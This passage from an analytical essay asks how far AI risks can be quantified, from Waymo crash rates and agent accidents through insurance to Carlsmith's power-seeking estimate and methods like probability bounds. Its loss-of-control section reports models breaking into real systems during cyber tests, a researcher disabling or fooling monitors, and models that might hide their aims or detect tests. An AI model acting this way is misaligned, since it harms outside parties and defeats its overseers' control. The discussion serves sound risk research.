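| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had about three of the most serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance in so small a count, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. This range is based on counted crashes and is narrow by the standards of AI risk.

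Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data that others need to repeat the analysis. In its own comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

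The two analyses can differ considerably. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that IIHS found a crash rate 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. Waymo's own comparison found a rate of injury crashes 90% lower in San Francisco and 84% lower in Austin. Part of the difference comes from what each analysis counts. Waymo's injury figures exclude crashes in which nobody was hurt, add an allowance for unreported human crashes, and adjust for the busier streets where its taxis spend more time. The IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported, and they kept only 22% of 736 crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026). They could calculate a rate only for Waymo because they had no mileage data for the other companies.

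Deaths are much harder to measure than injuries. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the 3/*n* rule requires

3 / (1.2 per 100 million) = 250 million miles

without a death to show that a fleet does better than that. A single death raises the requirement to about 400 million. To measure a death rate to within 20%, an analyst needs about 100 deaths. At the human rate, that would take about 8 billion miles, or 30 times what Waymo has driven. At a fifth of the human rate it would take 40 billion. The target is uncertain too, since the national average includes country roads and motorways, where conditions are very different from those on city streets.

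The injury rates should hold reasonably well for next year on the same streets. They are weaker evidence about new places, because Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and none of the cities in it gets much snow. The company also changes its software, so the published rate is an average over several versions. But injuries are frequent enough that a much worse version would soon raise the count noticeably.

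### Agents that can do almost anything

General-purpose agents have no standard unit of exposure comparable to the mile in driving. One task may be renaming a file and the next transferring a company's money, so an accident rate per task depends heavily on which tasks people assign.

Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks in three months without a serious accident. If the tasks were independent trials of the same system, the chance of an accident would be below 3 in a million per task. If the company then replaces the model, this record applies only to the extent that the new model behaves like the old one, which nobody has yet established. Supporting a rate of 1 in 100 million would take 300 million tasks without a serious accident. That would take 75 years at the same pace, but developers replace their models within months.

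The million tasks aren't independent trials either. Two accountants may misread an unusual invoice in different ways, but two copies of one model will often misread it in the same way. Survey statisticians handle a similar problem, people in one household giving similar answers, by reducing the sample size:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number that involve the same kind of situation, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of those *m* tasks. If the million tasks fall into 100 kinds of situation, each with 10,000 tasks, and the correlation is 0.1, the company has the equivalent of about 1,000 independent trials. The limit on the accident rate rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 1,000. When the rare situation arises, thousands of copies may fail on the same day.

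Taxis share this weakness, since every car in a fleet can run the same faulty software. But most crashes involve only one or two of a fleet's cars. A car can damage only what is near it, while an agent with the right passwords can damage anything its owner's network can reach. Outsiders can also deliberately cause an agent's accidents, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it will read.

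Breaking an agent's failures into steps doesn't make up for the missing record, because nobody has a complete list of the ways an agent can fail. Jackson and colleagues describe one attempt to make the list more systematic, which adapts probabilistic risk assessment. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and the parts of society it can affect, and trace how each could lead to harm. They report a broad band of risk instead of a single probability, along with the assumptions behind it, but they still need evidence that the true value lies within the band. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, though one of them, Anna Katariina Wisakanto, helped to create it.

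A company can make an agent's accidents easier to measure by giving it one job, keeping the same version for a year and counting every task. Measuring the accidents of an agent that only matches invoices to orders would be more like measuring a taxi's than a general-purpose agent's. But the company would lose much of what makes general-purpose agents useful.

### The four cases side by side

| Condition | AI-assisted cybercrime | Biological attack using AI | Self-driving taxis | General-purpose agents |
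|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable events | Yes | Hardly any | Yes | Yes, but tasks differ greatly |
| Stable process | Partly: methods and costs change every year | No: AI changes how many people are able to attack | Mostly, on the same streets | No: models change within months |
| Frequency data | Yes, but sources conflict | Almost none | Good for injuries, thin for deaths | Incidents, usually without a count of tasks |
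| Estimable steps | Mostly | Laboratory work yes, motives no | Yes, but counting is better | No complete list of failures |
| No adapting adversary | No, but there are many separate criminals | No, and one attacker may be enough | Mostly | Partly: outsiders can plant instructions |
| Observable precursors | Yes: smaller attacks | Few, though trials can test some steps | Yes: minor crashes | Yes, but companies report them unevenly |
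| Is a number defensible? | For the baseline, roughly; for AI's effect, not yet | No | For injuries yes, for deaths not yet | Only for a fixed version doing a narrow job |

Classifying a risk as misuse or accident does little to show whether it can be quantified. Ransomware and biological attacks are both misuse, but ransomware attacks happen every day, so an analyst can check a forecast against the next year's losses. Self-driving taxis and general-purpose agents both have accidents, but only the taxis have a count of miles from which to calculate an accident rate. Of the six conditions, only the absence of an adversary separates accidents from misuse, and it does so imperfectly because an outsider can trick an agent into causing harm. The cases differ more in whether anyone has counted the events and whether next year's system will resemble the one that produced them.

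A single estimate for "AI misuse" would hide the difference in uncertainty between cybercrime and biological attacks. Suppose the expected losses from cybercrime are known to within a factor of ten and those from biological attacks only to within a factor of 1,000. If the two are similar in size, the total is almost as uncertain as the biological part, and better data on ransomware would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

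### What insurers will cover

Insurers lose money if they misjudge which of these risks to accept. In 2025 several American insurers, including AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude claims arising from AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

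The insurance industry's stated worry is mainly that many losses will happen at once. Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, said in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose agent went wrong, but not 10,000 losses caused together by one AI provider's mistake. Copies of one model can fail together in the same way, so an insurer can't solve the problem by signing up more clients who use that model.

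Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first tests a client's system, and the policy can pay if the system later performs much worse than it did in the test. For example, the client might have a claim if a chatbot answered correctly 95% of the time in the test but 85% of the time a year later. Insurers have also studied self-driving cars using claims data, as they usually do. Waymo mentions work with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared claims against its taxis with claims against people driving the newest cars.

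These decisions are only a rough test of whether anyone can quantify a risk. An insurer may exclude a risk it can estimate because clients won't pay enough, or because it would rather sell them a separate policy. An underwriter may also cover a risk it can't estimate, since it can profit as long as the price is high enough, as Keynes pointed out about the *Waratah*. And if a policy has a maximum payout, the insurer doesn't need to estimate losses above it. With a cap of $25 million, an insurer can cover a faulty chatbot without estimating how likely the same model is to cause $25 billion of damage elsewhere.

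## AI loss of control and structural risks measured against the conditions

If people lose the ability to correct the AI systems they rely on, nobody can cap the damage the way an insurer can cap its payout for a faulty chatbot. This has never happened on a large scale, so its frequency can't be estimated from past cases. People who want to estimate its probability have instead broken it into steps, as nuclear engineers did with meltdowns.

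### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will take power from humanity because their objectives differ from what people intended. Carlsmith gave each step a probability assuming all the earlier steps had happened, then multiplied the probabilities together. The table compares his figures with those of two imaginary readers, one ten percentage points lower on every step and one ten points higher, capped at 100%.

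| Step, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Lower reader | Higher reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
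| Some AI in use does seek power, with damage above $1 trillion | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 1.6% | 13% |

The two readers never differ by more than 20 percentage points on a step, but one reader's total is eight times the other's. If one were 20 points below Carlsmith's estimate on every step and the other 20 points above, capped at 100%, their totals would be 0.4% and 26%, a factor of about 70 apart.

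Real reviewers differed far more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the total above 77%, while the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, about four million times lower. With six equal steps, Soares would need about 96% at each and Thorstad about 8%, so the gap reflects large disagreements about individual steps rather than small ones that compounded.

In 2022 Carlsmith said that his own estimate had risen above 10%. Raising every step by ten points would be enough for that, and so would the passage of time. AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves, and companies compete to sell them. Someone who treats the feasibility of such AI and the incentive to use it as settled, and keeps Carlsmith's other four figures, gets

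0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%

Splitting a claim into steps can also lower the estimate too far, because it is hard to judge a later step while imagining that the earlier ones have happened. By the time AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, people will already have failed to prevent a great deal, which should raise the chance that they fail again. Six steps at 50% each multiply to 1.6%, but steps at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% multiply to 14%. Listing six things that must all go right for humanity to stay in control could produce the opposite bias.

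The trillion dollars of damage is the most useful step for checking Carlsmith's estimate, because everyone would notice it. His figures imply a 13.5% chance of reaching that step by 2070. But if no such damage had occurred by then, that would barely help us judge whether his 13.5% or someone else's 1% was the better estimate.

### What tests can measure now

Testers can measure some of what these estimates depend on. They can find out what a model can do under stated conditions, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its simulated company network. They can also count how often a model misbehaves in a defined test.

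Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate of this kind. The institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 36%. The number is defensible because an outsider could check it by repeating the test, but it describes only one model doing one kind of task with its safeguards off.

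Much lower rates come from searching through large numbers of past runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other times its models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed a model could have got online, and the fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

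The smaller search found three cases in 141,000 runs, or 1 in 47,000, and the larger one found four in 481 million, or 1 in 120 million. But the larger search included training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, where a model may have had no outside system to attack. Estimating the risk per run requires knowing how many runs gave the model an opportunity, and nobody has published that count. The four cases also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are closer to one independent event than to four. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic filter had flagged, so if Claude tends to overlook some kind of misbehaviour in itself, searching more transcripts this way won't reveal it.

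Safeguards can also be tested. For METR's June progress report (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have raised the alarm almost immediately, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. That conclusion holds only while models plan in writing that a monitor can read and understand.

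### What tests can't reach yet

The middle steps of Carlsmith's argument concern AI that could win a struggle with the people in charge of it. Every safe test uses a model that people can still stop. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that a model is well behaved and assigns 5% to the possibility that it behaves well only while people can stop it. She would expect good behaviour in every such test either way, so even a million clean results should leave her probabilities unchanged.

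She can test the less pleasant theory, that the model is biding its time, by measuring how well it can keep its aims out of its written reasoning and recognise which situations are tests. It would need both abilities, so if it is bad at both, the theory becomes less plausible. This evidence applies only to the model she tested, since a more capable successor may be better at both.

Extending a trend from one model to the next doesn't solve this. If three successive models misbehave in 8%, 4% and 2% of tests, the same trend would give about 0.1% four models later. But the rate could be falling because the models are getting safer or because they are getting better at recognising tests. Astronomers could check their extrapolation from small asteroids to large ones against telescope surveys, but nobody can check an extrapolation to much more capable models that don't exist yet.

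Society's response is the other missing quantity. People do react to small failures. The UK institute, for example, no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests. But that was an easy change, made by a safety organisation after the incident was over. It is weak evidence about whether a government would shut down a system that its economy or armed forces depended on, particularly if a rival kept a similar one running. Carlsmith's 40% probability that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a permanent loss of power is largely a judgement about this response.

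### Risk reports written in words

Anthropic regularly assesses the danger from its own models and publishes the result in words rather than numbers. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of harmful autonomous action "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating therefore responds to evidence, but a reader can't tell from it whether the company thinks the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

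Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a probabilistic risk assessment, but without the numbers. It distinguishes known misbehaviour, hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and hidden misalignment that pervades everything a model does. For each, the argument depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and whether safeguards would limit that harm. Anthropic judges severe, pervasive hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would limit the resulting harm.

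These phrases are vague enough that two careful readers could assign them very different probabilities. One might take them to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of such misalignment and a 20% chance that the safeguards fail, which gives a combined probability of 1 in 5,000. The other might take them to mean 5% and 40%, which gives 1 in 50, a hundred times as high.

Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, the way it trained the new models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they can fail separately. If someone starts with even odds and each argument is 3 to 1 evidence against misalignment, four independent arguments reduce the chance of misalignment to 1 in 82. If all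 four would fail for the same reason, the chance is 1 in 4. The real arguments probably fall between these two cases, because the good record of earlier models and good test results are both weaker evidence if models can hide what they are doing. Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to be good at this, but lists as a limitation that they may be better than it believes. It also acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

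A figure such as 0.3% would suggest a measurement nobody has made, which is a fair reason to describe the risk in words instead. But words hide disagreement that a figure would expose. Anthropic and an outside reviewer might both accept "low" even if Anthropic put the risk at 0.3% and the reviewer put it at 3%.

### METR's reviews of the evidence

METR has more than once accepted Anthropic's conclusion without fully accepting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk of AI automating research, but agreed with the rating because of other evidence. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report. They called their review relatively lightweight. They had only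 the report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised the outcome as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

METR had much more access for its November review, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for loss of control because it affects how soon the much more capable models arrive. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

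Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets that numerical threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in the private version of its report, the company put the speed-up just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

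The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own estimate for October was also about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to establish whether the true value was above or below 2. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale, which Cotra quotes, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

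An outsider can't fully trace how METR reached its figure either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, though METR is at least a second party that saw the data. Even a perfectly measured speed-up would be only one input to an estimate of catastrophic risk, because it would show how fast the models are changing but not what they will do.

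### Harms with no event to count

An analyst can describe what losing control of an AI system would look like, but for many structural risks it is hard to decide even what to count. For example, an electricity company might replace its control-room staff with AI over ten years, through small changes that each save money and would be easy to reverse. By the end, nobody left at the company could run the grid by hand. The company would have become dangerously dependent on AI, but not in any particular year, so an analyst couldn't apply the 3/*n* rule, which requires distinct events to count.

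The analyst could choose a narrower event, such as a week-long blackout that happens because nobody can take over from a failed AI. Grid operators could report such blackouts, and in time there might be enough to estimate a rate. But a more precisely defined event covers less of the original worry. This rate would leave out lost skills that had not led to a blackout, and the power that the AI supplier had gained over the company.

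Racing between states or companies poses a different problem because the harm it causes is usually recorded under another category. If a developer shortens its testing to keep up with a rival and its agent then wrecks a customer's network, a database will record an accident. An analyst can treat racing as a factor that changes the accident rate. If there would be one serious accident a year without the pressure to hurry and three with it, racing accounts for two of the three. But this calculation requires the accident rate in a world with the same technology and less competition, which nobody has observed.

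The choice of system boundary matters before any calculation. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management as starting with a definition of the system's limits and its surroundings, including wider economic and political conditions. If an AI agent is faulty, most of the cause may lie inside those limits, but much of the cause of an AI race lies in what other states and companies are doing, which no single developer can observe or control.

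### Causes that feed back

The usual methods for combining steps fail when there is feedback. In a reactor's event tree, a power cut can lead to a meltdown, but the meltdown doesn't cause the power cut. In a race, however, each side's progress is both a cause and an effect of the other's.

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races with equations of this kind between the world wars. Suppose two states would each spend £10 billion a year on military AI for their own reasons, and each adds a fraction *b* of whatever the other spends. When both stop adjusting, their spending *S* satisfies

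S = 10 + bS

S = 10 / (1 − b)

With *b* at 0.5, each state spends £20 billion a year. At 0.9, each spends £100 billion. If the analyst knows only that *b* is between 0.85 and 0.95, spending could be anywhere from £67 billion to £200 billion. At 1 or above, it grows without limit. An error of about 6% in the strength of the reaction can double the estimate. States also change how strongly they react, for instance after an election or a crisis, so a careful estimate from past spending may not apply next year.

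AI that speeds up AI research is another feedback loop. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next and on what gets in the way. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic had removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version. An outsider would need that analysis to judge how strong the feedback is.

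Some methods handle dependence between steps better than simply multiplying their probabilities. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. These suit a cyberattack whose later stages are possible only if the earlier ones succeed. But a standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop, such as two states' spending each affecting the other's. An analyst can avoid the loop by giving each year its own copy of every quantity, so that one state's spending in 2027 affects the other's in 2028. She then needs to know how strongly each quantity affects the others in every year, and the errors grow the further ahead she forecasts.

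Jackson and colleagues limit their paper to catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, and leave out job losses and bias. Murray and colleagues don't claim their six-step method covers diffuse harms either. The method requires an identifiable scenario with a number of attempts, a chance of success and an amount of harm from each success, and a slow loss of human skills has none of these.

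### The two classes side by side

| Condition | Loss of control | Structural risks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable events | Small incidents, but not the catastrophe | Hardly any: many are single, long processes |
| Stable process | No: new models arrive within months | No: states and companies keep reacting to one another |
| Frequency data | Rates from tests, and incidents whose rate depends on which runs count | Figures on spending or use of AI, but no count of harms |
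| Estimable steps | Present abilities and behaviour, but not those of far more capable AI or society's response | Only partly, because effects feed back on causes |
| No adapting adversary | Doubtful: a model may recognise tests or hide its aims | No: rivals adapt, sometimes to the estimate itself |
| Observable precursors | Yes, but nobody knows how likely they are to grow | Some, though people disagree about what counts as a warning |
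| Is a number defensible? | For behaviour in a defined test, yes; for catastrophe, no | For a few narrowly defined events, perhaps; for the whole class, no |

Publishing an estimate of who will win a race can affect the race itself. If a government publishes an estimate that its rival has a 40% chance of reaching some military capability first, the government's generals may ask for more money, and the rival may respond.

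### The case for a rough estimate

The strongest reply from people who publish such numbers is that a rough explicit estimate can be criticised and improved, while a vague warning can't. Carlsmith's work supports them, because his reviewers could say which steps they rejected, which nobody could do with Hubinger's 10%. Readers could also raise the estimate when AI agents became useful sooner than many had expected. Someone who calls the risk negligible but gives even odds to each of the six steps has to explain why the resulting 1.6% is negligible for a catastrophe of that size.

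This is a good argument for publishing the steps, but a weaker one for publicising the total. Most of the criticism and revision would have been possible even if Carlsmith had never multiplied his six figures together. People also repeat the total without the steps, so "5%" or "10%" circulates with no sign of which assumptions produced it.

The fact that an estimate can be improved doesn't mean it will be. Weather forecasters improve because they can check each forecast against the next day's weather. Carlsmith's reviewers had his reasoning but no such feedback, and their estimates differed by a factor of four million. Participants in the 2022 tournament argued about extinction for months, and few changed their minds. New evidence will come first for the steps that can be tested, such as whether models can evade monitoring. The overall estimate could remain just as uncertain, because it also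 depends on the behavior of far more capable AI and on how people respond to it.

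## What can be said when no single probability is defensible

An analyst who can't defend a single probability for a catastrophe may still be able to defend a limit on that probability, or a claim about what would change it. These weaker claims are easier to support but useful for fewer decisions.

| Statement | Example | Evidence it needs | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | At most 3% a year | A long record without the event, from a stable process | Accepting the risk, if 3% is tolerable |
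| Interval | Between 1% and 5% | Separate support for each end | Any choice that would be right across the whole interval |
| Order-of-magnitude band | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | Reasons to exclude the neighbouring bands | Ranking risks that are far apart |
| Conditional claim | If a model passes this test, the yearly risk rises by one percentage point | A model of the causes, with trials of some steps | Preparing safeguards before a model passes |
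| Belief and Plausibility | The evidence supports 17% and leaves 67% possible | A separate weighing of the evidence for and against | Choosing between protection and more research |

### Bounds and intervals

In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) uses "bounded uncertainty" for cases where people know only that a probability lies between, say, 10% and 20%. An interval from 1.99% to 2% is almost as good as a single number, while one from 1% to 99% is almost useless.

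A regulator can sometimes decide without narrowing the interval. In one of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. If the benefits could be as low as $50 million, the regulator would need to know more.

Often a decision depends on only one end of the interval. If a safety rule is worth adopting only when the chance of disaster is above 0.2%, a defensible lower bound of 1% is enough to justify adopting it, and a defensible upper bound of 0.1% is enough to justify rejecting it. Incomplete risk models can supply a lower bound if their inputs are sound. A survey of experts alone can't supply either bound, because the truth may lie outside the range of their opinions.

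### Order-of-magnitude bands

The adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment that Jackson and colleagues praised comes from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025). In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, they argue that where past data are scarce, assessors should place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of looking for precise probabilities.

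An estimate calculated from imprecise inputs is even less precise than they are. If a disaster has a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 and would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, the expected toll is between 0.1 and 10 deaths a year. That range is enough to rank the disaster below a risk with an expected toll of 500 deaths a year, but not to rank it above or below a risk with an expected toll of 3.

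Wisakanto and colleagues compare their bands to probability bounds analysis, a method that carries intervals through a calculation. It can also handle failures whose connection is unknown. If two safeguards fail with probabilities *p* and *q*, then whatever the dependence between them,

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

Suppose each of two safeguards fails between 1% and 10% of the time. An analyst who assumes independence gets a 0.01% to 1% chance that both fail. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 10%, a range that is less useful but much harder to dispute.

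### What rounding costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, America's military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tells this story and measures how much accuracy forecasters lose by using categories instead of numbers.

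They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and recalculated its Brier score. With three equal categories, for example, a forecast of 95% becomes 83.3%. For someone whose 95% forecasts come true 95% of the time, the expected squared error rises by 29%, from 0.0475 to 0.0611. The table gives the average increase in error they found.

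| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as defined in US intelligence guidelines of 2015 | 0.7% | 6% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three, such as low, moderate and high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Two, such as likely and unlikely | 31% | 562% |

The superforecasters' median loss with two categories was 142%, which looks so large partly because their original errors were so small. But every group lost accuracy on average under every scheme, so the numbers contained information that the categories left out.

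This result may not extend to unprecedented catastrophes. The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues caution that the data don't cover horizons of several years. Also, precision helps only if the extra digits reflect real knowledge. The researchers could check this by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but nobody can do that for forecasts of extinction.

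The results for low probabilities are mixed even within the study. When the researchers rounded estimates below about 14% to the middle of that range, superforecasters' estimates became less accurate, but the typical logarithmic score for forecasters as a whole improved by 7.5%. Much of that gain may come from correcting rash forecasts of zero, which this score penalizes severely. The gain doesn't show that people can't tell a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk.

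Rounding can hide disagreement, as Anthropic's verbal ratings can. On a scale of seven equal categories, the 2022 tournament's figures of 0.38% and 12% for extinction by AI would both count as "remote". Order-of-magnitude bands would separate them without implying that anyone can justify a figure as precise as 0.38%.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A conditional claim states how much a given change would raise a probability, without stating the overall probability. Regulators can set limits on that increase. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. They prefer percentage points to relative increases because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise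 in deaths from shark attacks.

The increase in risk attributed to a model depends on the starting point. Suppose a rule allows each new model to add up to 0.1 percentage points to the risk from models already in use. Ten companies could each release one model within that limit and together add a full percentage point. If each company also includes the models it expects from competitors in the starting point, each can justify acting recklessly by expecting the others to do the same.

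A risk threshold is the highest estimated risk that a regulator or company will accept. British nuclear regulators use two. They treat a member of the public's annual risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries that use two thresholds, operators must reduce a risk that falls between them until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

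Choosing the threshold is a value judgement, so even a perfect estimate of the risk from AI wouldn't settle it. Countries choose very different thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, while under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, the threshold is 1 in a billion.

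AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards once a model has it. Testers can check for such an ability far more reliably than they can estimate how many people would misuse the model or how well society would defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

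Even if a model can be tested precisely, the right threshold for the test depends on how many people would attempt an attack, which nobody has measured. Suppose society accepts an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a biological disaster. If ten people a year would attempt an attack, the model can raise each attacker's chance of success by at most 1 in 10,000. If 1,000 people would try, the limit is 1 in a million.

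A practical advantage of capability thresholds is that a company can decide which test results will require which safeguards before it has a finished model to sell. If the safeguards depended directly on a risk estimate, the company would have a reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform these decisions but not determine them until the estimates are more reliable.

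Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers have used capability thresholds to avoid the harder question of how much risk they would accept after applying safeguards. They reviewed the published frameworks of five companies in early 2025 and found that none stated an acceptable level. They want companies to publish numbers for their uncertainty, even if the numbers are guesses.

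Asking companies to state an acceptable level of risk is easier to defend than asking them to guess the actual level. Companies choose the acceptable level rather than measure it, so a lack of data is no excuse for not stating it.

### A die with three hidden sides

Imagine that you are about to roll a six-sided die but have seen only three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses this die to separate three numbers that people tend to run together:

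- Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. You know of one star among six sides, so the Belief in a star is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against the outcome. Only two sides certainly lack a star, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- A natural estimate of the probability is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. If you turned the die over and saw the other three sides, both numbers would equal the true chance of rolling a star.

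For an AI catastrophe, Lohn divides an expert's confidence into evidence for it (*C*), evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which add up to 1. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

The probability formula leaves out ignorance, so the same stated probability can come from very different states of knowledge. Lohn's examples include these:

| Stated probability | Evidence for, or Belief | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
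|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 25% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 25% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% |

The expert in the first row claims to know everything relevant and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in four, while the expert in the second row knows almost nothing. A government might respond to the first by paying for protection and to the second by paying for research. The last two experts find the case for catastrophe equally strong but disagree about how much evidence there is against it, so their probabilities differ by a factor of 250.

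The formula for the probability is questionable when ignorance is large, because it assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportion as the evidence already seen. Someone who thought each hidden side of the die was equally likely to be starred or blank would put the chance of a star at 5/12, or 42%, instead of 1/3. The same approach would raise the second expert's 25% to almost 50%.

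Combining experts exposes another difficulty. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's confidence is ignorance, their combined Belief is

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%

If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, a standard method known as Dempster's rule gives

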